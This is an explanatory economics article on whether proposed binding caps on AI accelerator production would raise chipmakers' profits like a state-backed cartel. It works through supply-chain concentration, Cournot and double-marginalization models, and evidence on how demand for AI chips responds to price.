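# Would a binding cap on AI chip output enrich chip producers like a government-sanctioned cartel?

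## What is an AI chip output cap, and why compare it to a cartel?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. It is sold in one package with its memory. An output cap is a legally binding limit on the number or total performance of the chips that manufacturers may make in a given period. Proponents want to slow AI down. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, only a few companies can make them, and a chip plant is hard to hide.

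When a law limits the supply of something buyers badly want, the price rises, and if it rises far enough, sellers earn more by selling less. Oil exporters aim for this when they agree to pump less. A cap meant to restrain the chip industry could therefore increase the industry's profits, and chip companies might then have a reason to keep the cap in place.

### From silicon wafer to data center

Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon from a materials company. Equipment makers supply the machines that turn the wafer into chips. One of these machines, the EUV scanner, prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML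 builds it. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs), uses these scanners to make the H100's processor.

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator, and TSMC also does most of this packaging. Nvidia designs the chip and sells the finished product but owns no chip plant. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which put the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so they are both buyers and suppliers.

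Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how concentrated each of these markets is, and the table gives its market shares, mostly for 2025. The foundry figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Main firms | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% together |
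| Chipmaking equipment | Five firms | 70% together |
| EUV scanners | ASML | 100% |
| Foundry (most advanced processors) | TSMC | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together; the largest has about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | about 86% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together |

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the squares of its firms' market shares add up to more than 1,800, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu reports 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, 4,174 for HBM and 8,100 for advanced packaging. A high score doesn't prove that a firm can set its price, but newcomers could not undercut these firms quickly because a rival supply chain would probably take more than a decade to build.

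The stages depend on AI to very different degrees. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video. A cap on AI chips would therefore affect nearly all of the output of the advanced packagers and HBM makers. Most of the foundry's advanced processors go into other products, such as smartphones, which the cap would not cover.

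### What the proposals would do to chip production

Most plans for limiting AI by treaty restrict what people may do with chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), for instance, assumes a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. Few plans limit how many chips are made. Of the eight detailed proposals reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), two include production caps.

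One of the two is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories. Article VI covers chip production, and most of it is about monitoring, which takes no chips off the market. An international technical body would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor, through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, to its installation in a declared facility.

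The article also requires a plant to stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output or have not yet begun to. The halt lasts until the technical body accepts the plant's monitoring arrangements. TSMC and SK hynix could presumably satisfy the inspectors, so any halt at their plants would be short.

The last paragraph of the article allows an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, to cap total annual production of AI chips. The cap is meant to stop a country from building up so much capacity that it could leave the agreement and develop superintelligence quickly. It should still leave room to replace aging chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft has no number for the cap, no formula for finding one and no rule for dividing production among companies. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block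 a cap. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of using AI chips, so they mention a complete ban on new ones only as a fallback, in case monitoring and the prevention of smuggling prove infeasible.

Two other parts of the draft might affect chip prices at least as much. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers were using for near-leading models in August 2025, and Article VIII restricts research into better chips. Developers barred from training large models need fewer accelerators. The agreement could therefore reduce demand for chips while limiting supply, and a supply limit doesn't raise the price if buyers want fewer chips than it allows.

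The other proposal for a cap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is much closer to a cartel in design. Governments would set ceilings on the output of high-performance AI chips and give each manufacturer a production quota, coordinating through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The proposal's models include OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could be fined or lose its license or its access to lithography machines and design software. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change. Like the first proposal, this one doesn't give a number for the cap.

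Some proposals would stop AI chip production entirely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause on making new AI computing hardware, though it also notes that plant inspections could enforce a maximum number of chips. Two 2026 essays on the web forum LessWrong also propose a halt. *we need a hardware moratorium now* calls for ending the production and sale of new accelerators, and *systematically dismantle the ai compute supply chain* calls for getting rid of existing AI chips and the factories as well. A full halt could not enrich chipmakers through higher prices, because they would have no new accelerators to sell. If it spared existing chips, it would favor whoever already owned them.

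Bills in the US Congress take a different approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers and bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development and use export controls as one tool of foreign policy. Their summary of the bill lists no limit on chip production. Measures like these mainly reduce demand for AI chips, which tends to push prices down.

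That leaves two proposals with a rule that could work like a cartel's. Neither specifies how many chips the world should make, so anyone estimating how a cap would affect profits has to choose that figure.

### Elasticity, scarcity rent and cartels

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. If gasoline goes up by 10 percent and a commuter who has to drive to work buys 2 percent less of it, her elasticity is 0.2 and her gasoline bill rises by almost 8 percent. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is below one, as hers is. Sellers then take in more revenue when they sell less.

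Scarcity rent is income above what a supplier needs to keep producing, earned because supply cannot expand. Suppose a household next to a stadium would rent out its driveway for as little as $10. On match day drivers offer $40 because nobody can add driveways to the street, and $30 of that is scarcity rent. Something similar is already happening in the chip industry without a cap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that the main inputs for AI chips are so oversubscribed in 2026 that some customers offer double the regular price to secure supply.

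A cartel is a group of producers that agree to raise their joint profit by limiting output or fixing prices. If the only three bakeries in a town each agree to bake a third fewer loaves, the price of bread rises and all three may earn more. But each baker can then sell an extra loaf for well over what it costs to make, so each has a reason to break the agreement.

### The cartel argument in five steps

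The comparison between government chip policy and OPEC is older than the proposals above. In *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply…*, Lee (2024) warned of an "OPEC-style cartel" if the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ran their chip industries jointly. Lee, a law professor, worried about state direction, lost innovation and trouble with competition law. The argument about an output cap, set out below, is narrower because it concerns money.

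1. **Demand for AI chips is inelastic.** Buyers want computing power so much that a higher price puts off few of them. This fails if they respond by keeping old chips longer, writing more efficient software or dropping projects.

2. **The cap binds.** It holds output below what producers would otherwise make. A generous cap would not, and other limits may already be doing the work. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, expected in May that chip production would probably be the main brake on new AI computing capacity for at least a year. A cap set at the level of output the plants can already reach would change little until new plants opened.

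3. **The price rises by more than enough to make up for the lost sales.** If output falls by 20 percent, the price has to rise by more than 25 percent before revenue grows. Demand that is inelastic at today's price may not stay so at a much higher one, so a deep cut could lose revenue where a shallow cut would have gained it.

4. **Producers keep the increase.** Governments could take it instead, through a tax or by selling production licenses, and contracts signed before the cap may hold some prices down. "Producers" is also a loose word here. The designer, the foundry and the memory makers would all have a claim on the same money.

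5. **Producers therefore support the cap.** Finke raises the general possibility that someone might spend resources to keep an AI agreement in place even after safe and beneficial development has become possible. But this step can fail even when the other four hold. A company might profit from the cap and still expect to profit more from growth without one, or fear that governments will tighten it later. Nvidia's business also depends on bringing out better chips, which is research that the MIRI draft would restrict.

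Even if every step held, a capped chip industry would differ from a cartel in who chooses the quantity. A cartel aims for the monopoly output, the quantity at which a single seller would earn the most. Governments would choose the quantity for other reasons, and in the MIRI draft the main one is how soon a country could build superintelligence after withdrawing. The cap therefore need not match the monopoly output. It might be so loose that prices hardly change, or so tight that producers earn less than they would without a cap, and producers could not change it.

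The other difference is enforcement, which would help the producers. Bakers in a secret agreement have to police one another, but under an output cap, inspectors would count the chips and the state would punish any firm that made too many. Under the licenses that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, a newcomer would also need official permission to produce in volume, so high prices could not attract new suppliers as they do in an ordinary market.

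## When does limiting output raise producers' profit?

When an industry cuts its output, it loses the margin on the units it no longer sells but earns a higher price on the rest. Its profit rises as long as the extra revenue from the higher price exceeds the lost margin.

To see when limiting output stops raising profit, suppose the price of a chip is always 100 minus the number sold, so 10 chips sell for 90 each and 60 sell for 40 each. Each chip costs 20 to make, and the producers have no other costs.

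### Profit peaks at the monopoly output

If the industry sells 60 chips, the price is 40 and the margin is 20 per chip. If it sells one fewer, the price rises to 41, so the industry loses the margin of 20 on that chip and gains 1 on each of the other 59. Profit rises by 39, from 1,200 to 1,239.

Each further cut adds less profit than the one before, because fewer chips are left to earn the higher price and each chip given up carried a larger margin. Below 40 chips, further cuts reduce profit. Going from 40 to 39 gives up a margin of 40 and brings in only 39 from the higher price on the remaining chips, while going from 20 to 19 gives up 60 and brings in 19.

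The general rule compares two amounts:

- what the industry gains from selling one unit fewer, which is the rise in price times the units it still sells
- what it loses, which is price minus unit cost

Cutting output raises profit as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal at the monopoly output, which is 40 in this market, and cutting below that lowers profit.

| Output | Price | Revenue | Profit | Who would produce this much |
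|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 | Many competing firms |
| 53.3 | 46.7 | 2,489 | 1,422 | Two rivals |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 | A monopolist |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 1,500 | Any of them, under a cap of 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,200 | Any of them, under a cap of 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 700 | Any of them, under a cap of 10 |

Whether a cap raises profit depends on how competitive the industry is beforehand. With many competing firms, new ones enter until the price falls to 20 and no one earns more than cost. Any binding cap above zero would help that industry, and even a limit of 10 chips would raise its profit from zero to 700. A monopolist already sells the most profitable number of chips, 40, so any binding cap would lower its profit. Chipmaking is somewhere between these two cases.

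### Two rivals produce more than suits them

The standard way to analyze an industry with a few large firms comes from the French mathematician Augustin Cournot. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), he imagined two owners of identical springs who sell water in the same market. Each owner chooses the quantity that earns him the most, given how much the other sells. Economists call this Cournot competition.

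In the chip example, a firm maximizes its profit by making half the difference between 80 and its rival's output. Suppose the two firms start by splitting the monopoly output, so each makes 20 chips and earns 800. One firm then raises its output to 30. The price falls to 50, its profit rises to 900, and its rival's falls to 600. The rival's best reply is to make 25, which lowers the price to 45 and the first firm's profit to 750, less than it earned before expanding. The first firm then cuts its output to 27.5, the rival raises its own slightly, and after a few more rounds both settle at 26.7. Together they make 53.3 chips and earn 1,422, compared with 1,600 at the start.

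Each firm would earn more if both went back to 20, but neither gains by going back alone. Cournot concluded that producers can keep output at the more profitable level only "by means of a formal engagement". An output cap with quotas, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, is such an agreement. Quotas of 20 would raise each firm's profit from 711 to 800.

The two rivals can gain even from a cap somewhat below the monopoly output. With a cap of 30 chips, they earn 1,500 together. With a cap of 26.7, half their uncapped output, they earn 1,422, the same as without a cap. So in this market, any cut of less than half raises their combined profit, and a deeper cut lowers it.

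With more rivals, a wider range of caps would raise profit, because the firms' output would start further above the monopoly level. Three equal firms, the same number as make high-bandwidth memory, would produce 60 chips and earn 1,200 together. Any cap between 20 and 60 chips would raise their combined profit. These figures assume the example's straight-line demand and would change with a differently shaped demand curve.

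### Revenue can fall while profit rises

The industry's revenue is 1,600 whether it sells 80 chips or 20. Making 80 chips uses up all of that revenue, while making 20 costs only 400 and leaves a profit of 1,200. Revenue is highest at 50 chips, but profit is highest at a lower output. Cutting output from 50 to 40 reduces revenue by 100 and production costs by 200, so profit rises by 100.

Elasticity tells us about revenue only. Along the straight line in the example it changes from point to point, from 0.25 at 80 chips to 1 at 50 and 4 at 20. To see the effect of elasticity by itself, it's easier to hold it constant and ask what happens when output halves:

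- At an elasticity of 0.5 the price quadruples, so revenue doubles.
- At 1 the price doubles and revenue stays the same.
- At 1.5 the price rises by 59 percent, which isn't enough, and revenue falls by about 21 percent.

At a demand elasticity of 1.5, the effect on profit depends on how much the chips cost to make. A company with revenue of 100 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product) of 50 percent has a gross profit of 50. When output halves, its revenue falls to 79 and its costs fall from 50 to 25, so its gross profit rises to 54. If its gross margin were 75 percent, its costs would fall only from 25 to 12.5, and its gross profit would fall from 75 to 67. Halving output raises gross profit only if the margin is below about 59 percent.

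### A dominant designer may already be near the peak

A profit-maximizing monopolist never chooses an output level at which demand is inelastic, because cutting output slightly would raise its revenue and lower its production costs. It would keep cutting until demand was elastic and the revenue lost by making one fewer chip equaled the cost saved.

At that point the monopolist's margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity. In the example, the monopolist charges 60 for a chip that costs 20 to make, so the margin is two thirds of the price and the elasticity is 1.5.

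The same formula gives a rough estimate for Nvidia, which reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If Nvidia were a monopolist that chose its output freely, that margin would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. Demand would then be elastic at today's prices, and a cap would only move Nvidia further from the output it prefers. A company that already earns monopoly profits has little to gain from a cartel, whoever runs it. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) rates the risk of collusion at the leading edge of the AI supply chain as relatively low, in part because market leaders "can often make legal monopoly profits from their innovations".

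A cap just below the monopoly output would reduce a monopolist's profit very little, though, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. In the example, cutting output by 10 percent, from 40 chips to 36, reduces profit by 1 percent.

The figure of 1.3 is weak evidence, and not only because gross margin reflects the average cost of a chip rather than the cost of one more. The formula measures how buyers respond when Nvidia alone raises its price. Some of them would turn to AMD or to Google's chips. Under a cap on the whole industry those suppliers could not expand either, so buyers would have fewer places to go, and demand for AI chips in general is presumably less elastic than demand for Nvidia's. An industry-wide cap could then raise Nvidia's profit even where a cut by Nvidia alone would lower it. (How elastic that demand really is has to come from data on buyers.)

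Nvidia also doesn't choose its output freely at the moment. Its supply meets only about 70 percent of demand, according to *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026). A shortage that large means Nvidia charges less than the market would bear, which the formula doesn't account for.

Suppose the single seller in the example can get only 35 chips and charges 50 for each. Buyers want 50 chips at that price, so the seller meets 70 percent of demand and makes a profit of 1,050. It could raise the price to 65, still sell all 35 and earn 1,575. If the government then caps output at 30 and the seller keeps its price at 50, perhaps because it doesn't want to drive customers into designing their own chips, its profit falls to 900. If it instead charges 70, the highest price at which it can sell all 30, it earns 1,500. That is more than it earned before the cap, but less than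 it could have earned by raising the price without one. In a market already short of chips, a cap raises such a seller's profit only if it also makes the seller more willing to charge what buyers would pay.

Nvidia's spending suggests that it wants more chips to sell. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. A monopolist already producing more than the most profitable amount would be unlikely to do this, but one of two rivals would, because each gains by expanding when the other doesn't. The commitments therefore show that more output is profitable for Nvidia, but not whether it is profitable for chip designers as a group.

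### When each stage adds its own markup

The example so far treats a chip as the product of one kind of firm, but a real accelerator passes through several companies, and more than one of them can set its own price. TSMC dominates packaging, Nvidia dominates design, and Akimitsu finds that three firms hold 74 percent of the market for chip design software.

When successive firms in a supply chain have market power, each adds its markup to a price that already includes the previous firm's markup. Economists call this double marginalization.

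Suppose a foundry makes the chip for 20 and sells it to a designer, which resells it at no further cost. Both are monopolists. The foundry earns the most by charging the designer 60. The designer treats that 60 as its cost and earns the most by charging buyers 80, so buyers take only 20 chips. The foundry makes 800 and the designer 400, or 1,200 together. If the two merged, they would sell 40 chips at 60 and make 1,600.

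The designer stops at 20 chips because it doesn't count the foundry's margin. To sell a 21st, it would have to lower its price to 79 for every buyer, and its revenue would rise by only 59. It pays the foundry 60 per chip, so it doesn't sell the extra one. But the chip costs the two companies together only 20 to make, so selling it would have added 39 to their joint profit.

A chain like this already sells less than a monopolist would. Any binding cap has to be below its current output of 20 chips, and every cut from there lowers joint profit. A cap of 15, for instance, lowers it from 1,200 to 975. The two rivals in the earlier example would gain from a moderate cap because they make too many chips to maximize their joint profit, whereas the foundry and the designer would together gain from a rule that forced them to make more.

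Cournot had found the problem in a slightly different form. His two monopolists sell copper and zinc, which buyers combine into brass, and they set their prices at the same time. He showed that brass costs more when two owners control the metals than when one does, and that the price rises further with every additional ingredient that has its own monopolist. With the chip example's numbers, his version gives 26.7 chips and a joint profit of 1,422. The two rivals earn the same joint profit at 53.3 chips, but that output is above the profit-maximizing level, while 26.7 is below it. An accelerator likewise combines several inputs, including a processor, memory and packaging.

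Real supply chains weaken this effect. The two firms could agree on a quantity as well as a price, for example that the designer takes 40 chips for a fixed total sum. Their combined profit would then be 1,600, and they would only have to negotiate how to split it. Long-term supply agreements like those behind Nvidia's commitments may have some of the same effect. Competition within a stage also raises output, and the three memory makers do compete. Successive markups between stages lower output, so we can't tell from theory alone whether the AI chip industry as a whole now makes more or fewer chips than would maximize its profit.

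### Richer than today, or richer than without a cap?

Demand for AI chips has been growing, but the analysis so far has assumed that it is constant. Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was $115.8 billion, 103 percent higher than a year earlier. In a growing market, whether a cap seems good or bad for producers depends on what it is compared with.

Suppose demand in the example grows until the price is 200 minus the number of chips sold. Without a cap, a monopolist that sold 40 chips before the growth would now sell 90 at 110 each and earn 8,100. If a cap holds it at 40 chips, it can charge 160 for each but earns only 5,600. That is still more than the 1,600 it earned before demand grew.

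The table gives the same comparison for the other two industries. In each case, the cap freezes output at its level before demand grew.

| Industry | Profit before demand grows | Profit after, with output frozen | Profit after, with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | 1,600 | 5,600 | 8,100 |
| Two rivals | 1,422 | 6,756 | 7,200 |
| Foundry and designer in a chain | 1,200 | 3,200 | 6,075 |

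All three producers earn much more than they did before, but less than they would have without the freeze. Whether the freeze leaves the two rivals worse off depends on how far demand grows. If demand had grown only to 140 minus the number of chips, they would have earned 3,556 with the freeze and 3,200 without it. In this example, the rivals gain from a freeze when growth is moderate, but lose from it once demand passes 180 minus the number of chips.

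Without a cap, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, reaffirmed that forecast on December 1 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). Her earlier forecast was 70 percent, which Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, interpreted as the supply Nvidia could secure rather than a forecast of demand. The increase to 75 percent fits that interpretation, because Kress attributed it to better supply as well as growing demand and said that customers still wanted more than Nvidia could deliver, according to the Chinese news site 每经网's *英伟达临时CEO称AI需求旺盛，预计将持续至2028年* (2026). A cap would therefore stop growth that Nvidia expects to be able to supply and sell.

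If a cap froze Nvidia's output at this year's level, its prices would have to rise by roughly 56 percent to make up for the lost growth. Setting its revenue this fiscal year at 100, a 75 percent gross margin leaves a gross profit of 75 and costs of 25. Gross profit next year would be about 131 if revenue grew 75 percent at the same margin. To earn that much with output frozen and each chip still costing the same to make, Nvidia would need revenue of about 156. With a smaller price increase, it would earn more than this year but less than it now expects.

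The true threshold could be higher or lower. Some of the expected growth probably comes from better and more expensive chips, which a cap on the number of chips (though not one on total performance) would still let Nvidia sell. Suppliers might charge Nvidia more once chips were scarce and so take part of the gain. The 75 percent is also a forecast, and if demand for AI fell short of expectations, growth without a cap would be less profitable than it looks now.

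The training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues could also shrink demand. If the price in the example fell to 60 minus the number of chips, a monopolist would choose to make 20 chips and earn 400, three quarters less than before. A cap of 40 would not restore any of that profit, because the monopolist would already be making fewer chips than the cap allows.

### Mild, severe and near-total caps

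None of the proposals specifies the level of the cap, so theory only lets us classify caps by how far they hold output below what producers would otherwise make.

The cartel comparison works best for a mild cap, say a quarter below uncapped output. Such a cap cuts the two rivals' output from 53.3 chips to 40 and raises their profit by 12.5 percent. The same percentage cut would lower a monopolist's profit by about 6 percent and that of the foundry and designer by about 19 percent. So even a mild cap enriches producers only if competition had led them to make more chips than would maximize their combined profit.

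A severe cap lowers the rivals' profit too. If they have to cut output by three quarters, to 13.3 chips, their profit falls from 1,422 to 889. Costs that don't shrink with output make this worse. Designers keep paying their engineers, and foundries and memory makers have already paid for plants that would stand partly idle. If such costs were 800 in the example, the industry would make a profit of 400 under a cap of 20 and lose 100 under a cap of 10.

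A fixed cap can also go from mild to severe as demand grows, as the freeze did. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows for replacements and some growth, might instead loosen over time. Suppose chip output had doubled every year before the cap and a chip lasts five years. The chips due for replacement in the first year would date from when the industry was small, and would equal about 6 percent of the last uncapped year's output. Replacements would reach half of that output only in the fourth year. Unless the "modest expansion" were quite large, such a cap would nearly halt production at first and loosen later.

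*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a forum post, considers an extreme case: whether AI progress would slow if production of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, fell by 95 percent for a few years. The post assumes that such a cut would go against chip companies' business interests. This is true in the example, where a 95 percent cut leaves the two rivals with 2.7 chips and a profit of 206, about a seventh of their profit before the cut.

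The straight line assumes this result, because no buyer in the example ever pays more than 100. If demand for AI chips were instead very inelastic at every price, with a constant elasticity of 0.5, a 95 percent cut in output would multiply the price by 400 and revenue by 20. But an H100 that cost $30,000 would then sell for $12 million, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue would rise from $115.8 billion to about $2.3 trillion. Buyers would run out of money or make do with the chips they already own long before prices rose that far. An elasticity measured at today's prices may therefore be a fair guide to the effects of a mild cap, but it is close to useless for a near-total one.

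## How strongly does demand for AI chips respond to price?

The elasticity of demand for AI chips is hard to measure directly because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer pays, and demand has grown so fast that sales rise even when prices do. Economists and market analysts have instead studied related quantities, such as how much AI model output people buy at different prices, from which the response of chip demand must then be inferred.

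### From AI services back to chips

A cloud company buys AI chips because its customers want chatbots, coding tools and other AI services. Economists call this derived demand. A higher chip price reduces chip sales in two ways. It makes AI services more expensive, so customers use less of them, and it leads cloud companies to look for ways to run the same services on fewer chips.

Suppose chips make up half the cost of an AI service. If chips become 10 percent more expensive, the service costs about 5 percent more. If demand for the service has an elasticity of 1, customers use 5 percent less of it, and chip purchases also fall by 5 percent. The elasticity of demand for chips is then 0.5. If chips made up only a tenth of the cost, the elasticity of demand for chips would be 0.1.

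That example leaves out the second effect. The full formula is:

chip elasticity = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is the chips' share of the cost, η is the elasticity of demand for the service, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can replace chips with other inputs, such as engineers who make software run on less hardware. The formula assumes that the prices of those other inputs stay the same. With s at one half, η at 1 and σ at 0.5, the chip elasticity is 0.75. A small cost share makes chip demand less elastic only if customers give up AI services more easily than companies replace chips.

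Chips are a large part of the cost of a data center. Their share depends on whether the total includes the building, power equipment, networking and electricity, so the estimates below assume a share between half and two thirds.

For most customers, though, the AI service itself is a small expense. The median firm in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, an analysis of business spending from June 2026, paid $11.38 per employee per month for AI. Such a firm would hardly notice if the price doubled. The top 1 percent of firms paid $7,450 per employee per month, still a fraction of their payroll. At the research firm SemiAnalysis, spending on model output has reached about 30 percent of employee compensation, so a doubling of the price would hurt. Heavy users matter most for chip demand because the top 1 percent bring in the vast majority of the model companies' business revenue,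 according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

### What the token studies measure

AI companies sell model output by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The most careful estimate of how token use responds to price comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. Several hosting companies offer the same open-source model there at different prices, so the researchers could compare hosts of the same model on the same day. Their sample has 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day.

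Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, repeated the exercise with more detailed data licensed from OpenRouter. The table shows the elasticities from both papers.

| What the comparison holds constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's usual traffic for that model | 1.11 | −0.28 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

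The two papers' estimates differ in the bottom row, which has the strictest controls. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. In the licensed data the effect disappears, and higher prices go with slightly more use. One possible reason is that busy hosts raise their prices, which would hide some of the customers' response.

The 1.11 estimate, even if correct, measures how customers move between hosts. When one host raises its price, users can get the identical model elsewhere, and OpenRouter's software may switch them automatically. A chip cap would raise costs for every host at once. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of total token demand to be substantially smaller in the short run, though it could be larger over several years because firms take time to decide how much AI to use.

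*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower elasticity, about 0.06, from a comparison of different models on OpenRouter. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so this comparison understates how sensitive people are to price. The paper does not claim to show cause and effect.

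Changes over time suggest a stronger response. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported that token prices had fallen 40 percent since the end of June. In July alone, AI spending per employee rose 49 percent at the top 1 percent of firms and 9 percent at the median firm. If the price fall had caused the whole increase at the top 1 percent, the elasticity would be about 1.8. It probably caused only part of the increase, because AI use was growing anyway. In August, spending at the top 1 percent fell 9.7 percent, and Ramp warned that growth in volume might not make up for lower prices. But August is a holiday month, and Ramp often revises these figures, so neither month is strong evidence.

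AI investors hope that demand for tokens is elastic, because falling prices would then increase revenue. But if demand is elastic, a chip cap that makes AI services more expensive would reduce total spending on them, leaving less money to pay for scarce chips.

Demand for chips can respond to price even when demand for tokens doesn't, because some tokens need less computing power than others. Someone who switches from a leading model to a small one may use just as many tokens but far fewer chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a rise in the share of OpenRouter requests going to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, from 18 percent in January 2026 to 41 percent in June. Citadel Securities attributed the shift toward cheaper models to growing concern about the total cost of using AI.

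### Can people replace computing power?

AI companies also use chips for research, which the token studies don't cover. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses yearly data on individual firms to estimate how easily AI developers can replace computing power with researchers. In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so if computing power became 10 percent more expensive relative to researchers, a lab would use about 22 percent less of it per researcher.

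The estimate drops to −0.10, effectively zero, when the model accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading labs need to run. Labs would then need chips and researchers in fixed proportions, so a higher chip price would not lead them to replace chips with researchers. Whitfill and Wu stress that their data are thin. More recent work, such as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), still treats the question as open.

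Evidence on office work is even less direct. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.5 to 0.7 in US manufacturing, but notes that the estimate isn't specific to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that such figures don't transfer well because they lump many kinds of equipment together, and because the same technology can replace workers in one firm and assist them in another. If AI mostly replaces workers, firms can respond to a higher AI price by hiring people again, which makes demand for AI more elastic. This is harder to do if firms mostly need workers and AI together.

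### Rental prices

Companies that don't own AI chips can rent them by the hour, and rental prices are public. The newest chips rented for a median of $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026, as Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found from the listings of 75 providers. Chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older ones became cheaper. (The chips and providers in each group change over time, so these are rough comparisons.)

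Some customers pay far more than the median. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers fighting to rent Nvidia's B200 chips from Amazon at $14 an hour. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some companies pay more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

These prices show that some buyers value chips very highly, but estimating an elasticity would also require the number of hours rented, which is missing. The prices do confirm that tokens and chips are separate markets. Flight found that rental prices recovered in the summer of 2026 while token prices kept falling.

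### Testing the estimate from Nvidia's margin

The earlier estimate of 1.34 (rounded here to two decimals) came from Nvidia's gross margin and the Lerner rule, under which a monopolist's margin equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. That estimate used the average cost of a chip, but using the cost of one more chip makes little difference. Nvidia spends about $25 of every $100 in revenue on production. TSMC reportedly plans to charge 10 to 15 percent extra for high-performance chips that customers order beyond their forecasts, according to PC Gamer's *TSMC admits it's 'jealous' of memory chipmakers' margins*. If Nvidia paid 15 percent more for every part of an additional chip, the cost would rise from $25 to $29 and the elasticity from 1.34 to 1.41.

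Converting one firm's elasticity into the whole market's has a larger effect. Suppose Nvidia sells 86 of every 100 AI chips, in line with its market share. If Nvidia and its rivals all raise prices by 1 percent, an elasticity of 1.34 costs Nvidia 1.15 of those sales. If the rivals have no spare chips, the whole market shrinks by 1.15 percent, so its elasticity is 1.15. If they can sell 2 percent more, they pick up 0.28 of the lost sales, and the market's elasticity is 0.87.

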